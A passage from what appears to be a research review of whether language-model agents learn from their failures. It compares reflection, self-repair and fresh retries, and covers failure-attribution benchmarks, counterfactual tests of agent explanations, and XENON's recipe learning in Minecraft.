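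Reflection reached 963 in three attempts and regeneration took ten, so diagnosis mostly saved attempts rather than computation. With reflection, Claude Sonnet 5 took 108 seconds per task instead of 121, but it processed 133,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) instead of 105,000. Reflection increased token use in nine of the eleven models with comparable counts. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every task on the first attempt, so the experiment did not test how they recover from failure.

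### Failures that the judge explained

Reflection worked best when the feedback identified the defect. After the judge rejected a program for not following the method, 41 of the next 44 reflection attempts succeeded, compared with 38 of 101 with regeneration. When a solution was valid but not good enough, the feedback was only that the result had to improve, and 25 of the next 64 reflection attempts succeeded. The two kinds of failure may also differ in difficulty, since finding a better solution can be harder than correcting a fault in the method.

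GPT-6 Luna's failures were mostly of the second kind. Within three attempts, it solved 75 tasks with reflection and 76 without. By the tenth attempt, it had solved 80 with reflection and 77 without.

Much of the overall gain comes from one rule about labels. A program could label its solution "optimal" only if it had proved that no better one existed, and otherwise had to label it "feasible". The judge rejected 96 programs for breaking this rule, and Claude Sonnet 5 had written 92 of them. In one cutting task, its program found a solution with 87 pieces, which was the best possible number. But the program had compared only solutions that used the cutting patterns it had generated, so it had not ruled out a better solution that used other patterns.

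After reading the judge's reasons, the model revised the program to compare its answer with a lower bound on the number of pieces any solution needs. The new program returned the same 87 pieces, this time with a proof. Without reflection, the model made the same mistake in all ten attempts, although the original prompt stated the rule.

If these unproven claims count as passes, reflection solves 76 of 97 failures after one retry and regeneration solves 68, which reduces reflection's lead from 27 cases to 8. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 17 of the original 27.

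Revision also gave the model the old program, while regeneration did not, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the old code, the judge's reasons and the model's own advice. Claude Sonnet 5 might have fixed its label just as well by reading the judge's reasons without writing advice. Each model also made only one series of attempts per task and approach, so small differences may be due to chance.

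### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Researchers were already comparing repairs with fresh attempts in 2023. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Python problems. The model wrote several programs and ran them on the problem's tests. For each program that failed, it wrote explanations of the fault, each with a repaired version. If it wrote $n_p$ programs and $n_{fr}$ repairs of each, the total was

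$$k = n_p + n_p n_{fr}$$

and the competing copy of the model got $k$ fresh programs.

When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each once, its success rate was 1.05 times the rate from writing 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, its success rate was 0.97 times the rate from writing 22 fresh programs. A wider range of starting programs makes it more likely that one is close enough to fix, so repeatedly repairing a bad one was a poor use of attempts. Counting tokens instead of programs gave the same overall trends.

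The researchers then varied who wrote the explanations. GPT-3.5 repaired more programs when GPT-4 explained the faults, and with those explanations it beat fresh sampling at every budget. In a smaller study, 16 programmers explained the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% with its own. For the hardest problems, the success rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. Both conditions used the same failed programs and the same repair model, so the difference came from the explanations. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80.

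Newer models gain more from repair. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave four models from 2024 and 2025 five attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval problems. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair solved 93.3% of the problems and fresh sampling solved 90.9%, a difference of just four problems. Repair also did better for Llama 4 Scout (89.6% to 86.0%). The two methods tied for Qwen3 32B, and repair did worse for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B (76.8% to 79.9%). Repair used fewer tokens with all four models. However, it ran at temperature zero and fresh sampling ran at 0.8, so the feedback was not the only difference between the methods.

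Arimbur also tested the effect of explanation separately. After two rounds of repair, Llama 3.3 70B had gained 11.0 percentage points when it explained each bug in a sentence or two before fixing it, and 6.7 points when it went straight to the fix. For Qwen3 32B the gains were 6.1 and 3.7 points. This agrees with Reflexion's small test on Rust problems, where revision helped only after a written explanation. But Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt scores, which the repair instructions could not affect, varied by up to three points between runs.

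*DecompGym* did not separate the effect of the old code from the effect of the diagnosis. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated them by testing three small sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 programming tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. After a failure, the model received one of four prompts: the original task alone; the task with its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect; all of that plus the test output; or all of that plus the test output and an instruction to write a diagnosis before revising. The table shows the share of tasks the models solved within eight retries.

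| Model size (parameters) | Task only | With failed program | With test output too | With written diagnosis too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when the prompt left out their failed program. With the program in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. The test output made no measurable difference. Asking for a diagnosis made the models copy less, but it never significantly beat a fresh attempt and used at least 2.5 times as many output tokens.

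The choice of baseline can change whether feedback appears to help or hurt. For the smallest model, feedback appeared to add 12.2 points when Verma compared it with a single attempt, but it scored 6.1 points lower than fresh retries. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) likewise treats fresh samples as the proper baseline for repair in small code models.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that call software tools. Agents built on small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed. When the researchers replaced the failed call in the transcript with a different failed call, most of this tendency disappeared, which suggests that the models were largely copying text from the transcript.

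Across the six model configurations that Verma tested, the penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as first attempts got better, from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks on the first attempt to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. If the trend continues, seeing the failed program probably did little harm to the much more capable models in *DecompGym*, and may have helped them. But six small configurations are a weak basis for that prediction.

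### Correcting answers without outside feedback

In the programming experiments, the model received test results showing when it had failed. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could review and correct their answers without this kind of feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

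The researchers also ran a version in which they used the answer key to determine when the models should stop revising. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. As in Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment, using the key prevented the models from replacing correct answers. Without it, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer on GSM8K to a wrong one than to fix a wrong answer.

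Having several copies of a model criticise one another did no better than taking the most common of several independent answers when both methods used the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and answered 83.0% of the GSM8K problems correctly. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

A request for correction may also contain instructions missing from the original request. An earlier study reported that self-correction raised a model's score from 44.0% to 67.0% on a task that required writing text using a given set of concepts. When later researchers put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. An agent may similarly appear to learn from a failure when the retry prompt simply describes the task better.

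More recent models have not clearly overcome this weakness. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared first and second answers on three tasks and found no model that improved consistently. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the study, gained 0.6% on one task with objectively correct answers and lost 3.0% on another. People who reviewed their own answers improved on all three tasks. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so today's best models may do better.

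*Illusions of reflection* (2025) compared a plain retry with several reflection prompts in eight models. The plain retry did not differ significantly from two of the reflection prompts. Asking for an explanation gave the largest average gain, but the advantage was not significant in six of the eight models. The models repeated the same category of failure in 85% of the reflection attempts, more often than expected by chance.

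### Detailed critiques and a bare "wrong"

A reliable checker can tell a model that it failed without saying why. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how much the reason adds. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it had to colour points so that no two connected points matched.
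- In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld had the same logic as Blocksworld, but with unrelated words for the actions and objects.

A program checked each answer. Depending on the condition, it replied only that the answer was wrong, named the first error, or listed every error. In these three conditions, GPT-4 could see all its earlier answers and the replies. In the last condition, it received the original question each time with no history, and the program picked out any correct answer. The table gives the share of problems solved, with up to 15 attempts in the last four columns.

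| Problem | Single answer | Told "wrong" | Told the first error | Told every error | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having many guesses and a sound checker. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam and Marquez, 2023) had also found that detailed feedback made little difference to GPT-4's plans.

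Blocksworld is an exception to this conclusion. Naming the first error there raised success from 60% to 87%, compared with 68% for fresh attempts. The same kind of message didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, although the repairs follow the same logic. So GPT-4 may have depended on its familiarity with blocks to turn a named error into a better plan. Or it may have been too weak at the disguised problems to benefit from any feedback, since it solved only 4% of them with a single answer.

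GPT-4 was much worse as its own checker. It rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, and its success rate on graph colouring fell from 16% with a single answer to 2% with self-critique. Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld, where success rose from 40% to 55%.

Detailed feedback does seem to help newer models. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes plans for machinery, and separate software checks whether it can build a working controller for each plan. With full feedback, the system completed 76% of tasks using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 81% using Qwen3.7-Plus and 88% using GPT-5. Replacing the feedback with simpler messages to the same parts of the system lowered success for all three models. The study did not include a version that received the same number of fresh attempts.

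### Tasks with many steps

Agents that shop online or control a robot may need many correct actions in a row, and a bad diagnosis can misdirect all of them. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared Reflexion with plain retrying on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks. Both agents had the same first attempt, and the environment reset after each failure. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed within six attempts.

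| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

In the original Reflexion experiments, written reflections did not help on WebShop. In later tests with GPT-5.4 nano, reflections added 16 points there, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, retrying without reflections worked better on both sets of tasks.

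Bai and colleagues also repeated the ALFWorld and HotPotQA experiments using GPT-4o-mini. After six attempts at ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections completed 76.1% of tasks, and the agent that never saw them completed 74.6%. The difference is two tasks out of 134, whereas the original Reflexion paper reported an advantage of 22 percentage points. On HotPotQA, the agent without reflections improved from 36% to 50% by retrying and finished one point ahead of the agent with reflections. In the original experiment, plain retrying solved none of the questions missed at first.

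The totals were similar, but results on individual tasks differed. The ALFWorld agent with reflections completed 15 tasks that the plain-retry agent failed, but failed 13 that the plain-retry agent completed. In one WebShop task, the agent with reflections failed all six attempts, while the plain-retry agent tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. When the researchers hid the reflections at random a quarter of the time, ALFWorld success reached 81.3%.

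They then built VEX², a scheduler that prompts the model for several possible approaches and suggests how many of the remaining attempts to spend on each. After an agent failed to buy foundation in a particular shade, for example, the scheduler kept the shade but allotted three of the five remaining attempts to a different product, and the next attempt succeeded. VEX² outperformed plain retrying in all six combinations of model and environment, by 1.6 to 17 points. Part of the problem with Reflexion may therefore be that it commits every remaining attempt to one explanation for the failure.

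The agents above always got a fresh start, but those in *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) had to finish jobs in a private installation of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, after one of their tools failed. Gupta compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder. In the main experiment of 1,944 planned runs, the advice changed success by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 points in three comparisons, and missing outcomes left the last two inconclusive. Revised advice did better on six related tasks, succeeding in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. Because the agents were given the advice, the experiment is a better test of following a diagnosis than of making one.

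*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) includes a puzzle about unscrewing bolts in which a wrong move can lead to a dead end. In 72 matched retries, agents using GPT-5.6 models retried the same board from the start. The record of their previous attempt was either cleared, kept in full or replaced by an equally long summary of the failure that the agent had written. The full records and summaries changed the specific behaviour they targeted far more than the number of puzzles completed.

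Restarting can compete strongly with diagnosis when a restart is possible. *AquaMend* (2026) studies agents that fail because of false beliefs about their surroundings. Blind retries succeeded in 25% of episodes, a troubleshooting method in 56% and a complete restart in 80%. In separate episodes with irreversible actions, four recovery methods, including AquaMend's own, each succeeded only half the time.

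When failures are random, an agent may need neither a diagnosis nor a restart. In *AEROS* (2026), one step of a robot task failed half the time. One retry raised success from 49% to 79%, and a fixed fallback action that reset the faulty step raised it to 100%.

*AgentRewind* (2026) has a useful design for tasks where restarting would throw away work. The researchers let an agent run until it failed repeatedly, then made two copies of it with identical workspaces and memories. They asked both copies to work out what had gone wrong but let only one return to an earlier point, so the comparison measures how much going back helps. To measure how much diagnosis helps, researchers could instead let both copies go back and ask only one to explain the failure.

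### Finding the cause or passing it on

When a written diagnosis helps, the model may have worked out the cause itself or only repeated what the checker found. *DecompGym* mostly supports the second explanation, since reflection did best when the judge had already explained the defect. Similarly, models in Arimbur's repair tests fixed about 77% of errors when the message identified an undefined name, but only about 45% when a HumanEval program ran and gave the wrong output. In *FISRF* (2026), an ALFWorld agent's success rate fell by 6.3% without lessons from its failures and by 12.6% without guidance from a mentor component.

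When Claude Sonnet 5 learned that its program lacked a proof, it had to add a suitable check and connect that check to the label. This is a small example of means-end reasoning, but the check may have come from the model's training, and two other models included it in their first attempts.

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) suggests that agents have more trouble diagnosing a failure than fixing it. When a tool malfunctioned, agents most often tried the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. With a hint, GPT-5.4-Mini completed 84% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 78%, compared with 52% and 54% under a method that gave no hint. The researchers concluded that diagnosis was the main bottleneck. In *BenchTrace* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B usually recognised that an attempt had failed, but they also found the faulty steps and identified the underlying problem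 in fewer than 30% of cases.

Olausson and colleagues provide the best evidence that a diagnosis can add useful information of its own. Their tests reported only an error or an input that produced the wrong output. GPT-4's explanations of faults in GPT-3.5's programs led to more successful repairs than GPT-3.5's own explanations, so GPT-4 must have supplied useful information that GPT-3.5 had missed. In that experiment, however, one model found the fault and another repaired it, whereas a replanning agent has to do both.

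## Tests of whether the explanations are correct and whether agents act on them

An agent can recover from a failure even after explaining it incorrectly, as DEPS did when it blamed the lack of a crafting table it already had. It can also give a correct explanation but recover for some other reason. Researchers therefore need one test that compares the explanation with what went wrong, and another that changes the explanation to see whether the agent behaves differently.

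### A mug and a desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues print a transcript from ALFWorld in which their Reflexion agent fails, writes a note about the failure and succeeds on its next attempt. The task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt, the agent searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where the game lists both a mug and a lamp. It picks up the mug but apparently misses the lamp, and leaves to look for one. Desk 2 holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils, but no lamp. The agent still writes that it has found the lamp there and tries twice to use it. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

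In its note, the agent attributes its failure to the order of its search. It writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that next time it will go there, find the lamp and then look for the mug.

On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, again takes the mug first, and then turns on the lamp. The plan it writes along the way still puts the mug before the lamp. Judging from the record, the first attempt failed because the agent tried to use the lamp from the wrong desk. If so, the remembered location explains the success better than the stated lesson does. In their caption, Shinn and colleagues accept the agent's account, writing that it recognised it should have found the lamp before the mug.

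The agent may still have followed the note's lesson about order, since it went to the lamp's desk first, as it had planned. The mug happened to be on the same desk, so the transcript cannot rule this out. Running the agent with two edited notes, one with only the lamp's location and one with only the lesson about order, could do so. The transcript is also a single example that the researchers shortened and chose as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents succeed with a wrong lesson.

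### Finding the step that went wrong

To score many diagnoses, researchers give a model the log of a failed run and ask which step caused the failure. The best-known test set is Who&When (2025), in which annotators marked the earliest step whose error led to the wrong result. Its short logs average 9 steps and its long ones 29. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on Who&When. The table shows how often each model named the marked step.

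| Model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 long logs, so the gap between 25% and 39% would be four logs. Specialized methods help somewhat. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that searches the log by tracing how steps depend on each other. It found 46.0% of the marked steps in short logs and 29.1% in long ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 without it.

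Some of the wrong answers may be disagreements about what counts as the cause. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines runs in which the agent failed by omitting something. GPT-4o tended to name an early mistake, while the annotators had marked the later step where the agent gave up. Telling another model, Mistral-Small-24B, which of the two to name raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set of logs and from 5% to 31% on another. On three sets of these logs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, more often than any trained method the researchers tried.

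For *Who&When Pro*, researchers avoided the disagreement by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, so they knew which step was wrong in all 12,326 failed runs. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays a text game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in 56% to 59% of them. A simple classifier that counted the words in each step, and never compared one step with another, found it in all 311. The inserted errors evidently differed in wording from the agent's ordinary steps, so a high score on these runs need not mean that a model understood the failure.

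The three language models didn't seem to depend much on such cues, but they relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning. They lost 42 to 46 points when Xu and Gao deleted it from the logs. A diagnosis that depends on this reasoning will tend to miss mistakes that the reasoning doesn't mention.

### Scoring a diagnosis by the repair it leads to

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did without annotators. They collected 62 failed runs in which small models had worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A second model read each run, knowing only that it had failed, and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also restored the same state, repeated the agent's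 original action and let it continue five times. The score is the difference in success:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{placebo}}}{5}$$

where $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number of continuations that succeed after the replacement action and $n_{\text{placebo}}$ the number that succeed after the original one. The placebo removes the successes that the agent would have had just by trying again from that point. The agent never reads the diagnosis, so it cannot use it as a hint.

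Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, and the other twelve models scored between 32 and 48. No difference between models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

In one run, the agent had paid a customer the right refunds but sent an incomplete email. Seven models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead blamed the previous step, a correct refund of €2.66, and changed it to €12.26. After this wrong diagnosis, the agent failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times out of five with the original refund.

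Repairs at the step that most other models chose scored 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 for repairs at other steps. But the models that agreed most with the others were not always the best at repairs. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most others in 87% of cases, more than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairs. A model can repair a run without knowing everything that went wrong. In about half of the failures involving images, the agent had never opened an image. Two models that cannot read images still repaired such runs about as well as the average model, because getting the agent to open the image was often enough.

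Even a correct diagnosis may not identify the best repair. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) tested candidate repairs to ALFWorld runs that the small model Qwen2.5-7B had failed. The 7B model's chance of success was 25 points lower when they chose among the same repairs using trial runs of the larger Qwen2.5-14B instead of the 7B model. In one example, the best repair for both models was to go to the fridge, but at step 0 for the smaller model and step 20 for the larger one. A reasoning model that only read the logs chose much worse, partly because logs don't show what is inside closed cupboards. When given that information, it usually found the right action but picked the best moment for it in only 47% of runs. To choose well, a replanning agent would have to predict its own later behaviour as well as find its mistake.

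### Changing what the agent reads

None of these studies tests whether an agent uses its own explanation. To test that, researchers have to change the text and watch what the agent does. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed the written thoughts in the two worked examples of a ReAct prompt, the kind of prompt that Reflexion's household agent used. One version replaced the helpful thoughts with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step, and another reversed the order of the sentences.

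Two further versions are closer to replanning. In both, the researchers added two impossible actions to each example, such as putting down a spray bottle the agent wasn't holding, and followed each with the game's reply that nothing happened. Only one version included a thought explaining why the action had failed. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld tasks.

| Model | Original thoughts | Placebo | Reversed order | Failed actions added | Failed actions and explanations added |
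|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 43.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 41.0% | 42.5% | 47.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 36.6% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 30.0% |

All four models did worse with explanations of the failed actions than with the failed actions alone, GPT-4 by 13 points and Claude Opus by 23. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little. The GPT models' results with the placebo fit this, but Claude Opus lost almost half its successes with the placebo, so the content seems to have mattered a good deal for that model. GPT-4 and Claude Opus attempted only 60 tasks each.

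The type of example mattered much more. When both examples showed a different kind of household task from the one the agent had to do, no model succeeded more than 7% of the time, although the two kinds of task used mostly the same actions. The agents seemed to be copying the examples more than planning. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) came to the same conclusion in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, which added WebShop and more models, including GPT-4o.

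The main weakness of these experiments as tests of self-explanation is that the researchers changed only the examples, not the thoughts the agents wrote as they worked. There is some sign that the agents acted on those thoughts poorly. The next action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All these models are old, and newer ones may connect their thoughts to their actions much better.

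In other experiments, researchers changed the agent's own record, which sometimes had a large effect on its behavior. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes several. In one, researchers had models play a repeated game in which players can cooperate or exploit each other, and replaced much of the record of earlier rounds with invented cooperation. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, and weaker models changed less.

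In another study, researchers took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared as their own reasoning. A replanning agent that has written a false diagnosis may therefore be slow to correct it. A developer could perhaps reduce the problem by labelling the diagnosis as someone else's. However, the study used mathematics and logic problems, and the effect may differ in an agent that can test its diagnosis by acting.

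### Repairs that don't depend on the explanation

A capable agent may need little outside explanation to recover from a failure. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote programs for tasks such as the video game Seaquest. The researchers then changed the conditions so that the programs failed, and asked the agent to revise them without telling it what had changed. Of the failures that the programs' own checks had missed, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest and all 92 in the two other settings. It did about as well with no information as with a bare alert or a report on the failed run. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that agents recover only when they get better hints. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent's own account of the problem, if it wrote one, contributed to the repair.

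On harder tasks, an explanation may make no difference because it doesn't help the agent find a repair. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) covers 536 failed runs by teams of agents on long web tasks. Starting again without guidance repaired 6.9% of these runs, and neither self-reflection nor criticism from another agent did better.

Success rates alone can't tell a repair aimed at the failure from a general improvement. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) offers a way to separate the two, for agents that edit their own code after seeing a failed task. The method compares how often the agent fixes the failure it saw with how often it fixes another failure drawn at random. Suppose that any failure has a chance $r$ of disappearing whatever the agent edits, and that an edit aimed at the right cause has a chance $s$ of fixing a failure that remains. Suppose also that the agent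 aims at the cause of the failure it saw with probability $a$, and otherwise chooses a cause without regard to it. If $\pi_e$ is the share of failures with cause $e$, the expected difference works out as

$$\Delta = a\,s\,(1-r)\Bigl(1-\sum_e \pi_e^2\Bigr)$$

With four equally common causes, the last bracket is 0.75. If $a = 0.6$, $s = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, the agent's repair rate should be 18 percentage points higher for the failure it saw than for another one. An agent that always fixes the most common bug might repair many failures, but its $a$ and the difference would both be zero.

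### Reasons that the explanation leaves out

The written explanation may also differ from what the network has represented internally. Zheng and colleagues looked for this difference in seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick out the faulty step from the model's internal activity as it read the log. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found the step marked as faulty in 47.6% of short logs, while the model named it in 14.3% with the best prompt. The model's accuracy rose to 30.2% when they strengthened the connection between the parts of the network that seemed to locate the step and the parts that produced the answer.

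Zheng and colleagues conclude that models contain more information about a failure than their answers show. However, the probe was trained on annotated logs, and Xu and Gao's word-counting classifier shows that a trained classifier can find the marked step without understanding it. The improvement in the model's own answers is better evidence because it followed a change the researchers made to the network, although they used annotated logs to decide which parts to connect. If the finding holds for larger models, an agent could write a poor diagnosis and still make a good repair, because its next plan would draw on information it never wrote down.

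People also misreport their reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but that none gave its position as a reason. Nobody concludes from this that people cannot plan. Likewise, an agent's false or partial explanation is weak evidence that it doesn't reason about means and ends, because it may reason well but describe its reasoning badly.

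An incomplete or false explanation can also guide action. A cook who blames the recipe for a burnt cake when the oven runs hot can still improve the next cake by taking it out early. The Reflexion agent's note worked similarly if its only useful sentence was the one giving the lamp's location. This reply weakens the case for citing written explanations as evidence of reasoning. If an agent can reason well and still give a false explanation, it could also give a sensible explanation without reasoning well. The only way to tell whether it reasons well is to change its explanations and observe how it behaves.

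### A decisive test on a replanning agent

Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that such a test requires researchers to stop the agent partway through a task, restore the same state of the world several times, change only the record that the agent reads, and let the same agent continue. Researchers must also check that the restored world behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried this with 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The saved copies were identical, but what happened next differed from the original run in 9 states when failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common, because the copies left out the position of the random number generator. Comparing the copies only with each other would have hidden this fault, since they all agreed.

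The REFLECT method inserts a message about the error into a recorded conversation and lets the agent continue. Its controls are placebo messages and messages about the wrong step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its developers did not measure how faithfully they restored the original state.

The researchers could pause the Minecraft agent just after it fails to mine iron ore with its bare hands. They would first check the cause by giving one copy of it a stone pickaxe and seeing whether it gets the ore. They would then give other copies the same failure report and inventory but different explanations of the failure, written in the agent's usual style.

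| Explanation in the agent's record | An agent that follows the text | An agent that also checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Iron ore needs a stone pickaxe (true) | Makes a stone pickaxe | Makes a stone pickaxe |
| The ore is too far away (false) | Moves closer | Sees that it is next to the ore, and looks for another cause |
| The furnace has no fuel (from a different failure) | Looks for fuel | Sets the explanation aside |
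| None | Gets no guidance from it | Works out the cause from the report and inventory |

Further copies would continue with the agent's own explanation, unedited. For the placebo, an explanation from an unrelated failure, such as the one about the furnace, would avoid a problem in *Feedback That Backfires*. There, the substitute for the failed call was another faulty version of the same call and shared most of its words, so it could still prompt copying.

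If the plans were the same in every row, the text of the explanation would not have affected them, but the agent might still be reasoning. A modern model can reread the failure report and work out the cause again, perhaps in reasoning it doesn't store. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the test with the failure report hidden and the inventory still visible. If the agent still made a pickaxe, it might have planned well from the start. If it made one only when it had either the report or the true explanation, the failure would have guided its plan, whether or not it had stated the reason.

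## Experiments in which the rules of the world are changed or unknown

An agent that recovers from a failure in ordinary Minecraft may only be remembering a recipe, so some researchers test agents where remembered recipes don't work. The agent then has to revise its beliefs about which means lead to which ends, or form them from scratch. XENON's developers tested their Minecraft agent with changed recipes, and the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of games that nobody had written about.

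### How XENON learns recipes

*Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes XENON, an agent whose planner is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The only feedback XENON receives after each step is whether the step succeeded.

XENON keeps a dependency graph that records which items, and how many of each, the agent needs to get any other item. To plan, a program works backwards through the graph from the goal and lists everything the agent still lacks. The agent then chooses whether to mine, craft or smelt each item on the list. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver also worked backwards from goals, but people supplied its facts. Most of XENON's graph starts as the language model's guesses, which leave out some requirements and include items that don't exist in the game. The researchers added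 correct plans for only three goals.

When the agent first obtains an item, the program replaces the guess with a record of what the agent used. For crafting and smelting, it checks what disappeared from the inventory. For mining, it records the best pickaxe the agent was carrying, which may be better than necessary. If the agent first mined coal while carrying an iron pickaxe, the program would record an iron pickaxe as a requirement for coal.

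### Telling a wrong action from a missing ingredient

A bare "failure" is ambiguous. If the agent tries to smelt something and gets nothing, it may have needed to craft the item instead, or it may have lacked an ingredient. XENON separates these causes by elimination. For each item $v$ and action $a$, it counts the successes $S(a,v)$ and the failures $F(a,v)$, and it rules the action out when

$$F(a,v) \ge S(a,v) + x_0$$

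Lee and colleagues set $x_0$ to 2, so an action that has never worked is ruled out after two failures. They allow a second failure because an unreliable controller can fail even with the right action. The language model then chooses from the remaining actions, given examples of what worked for items with similar names.

Once all three actions have been ruled out, which takes at least six failures, the program treats the requirements as wrong and replaces them with ones taken from similarly named items the agent has already obtained. It also clears the counts, so the agent can try every action again with the new ingredients. If several revisions fail, the program treats the item as one that may not exist and removes it from the requirements of other items.

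The researchers also asked the language model to make these corrections itself, and some of its answers show why they preferred a program. In one case the agent had tried to mine an iron nugget. Players craft nuggets from iron ingots, and the agent had two, so only the action was wrong. When asked to correct the requirements, the model repeated its earlier guess of iron ore and a crafting table. When asked about the action, it wrote that the agent had no iron ore, although the inventory listed two pieces, and chose mining again.

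### Altered recipes and altered actions

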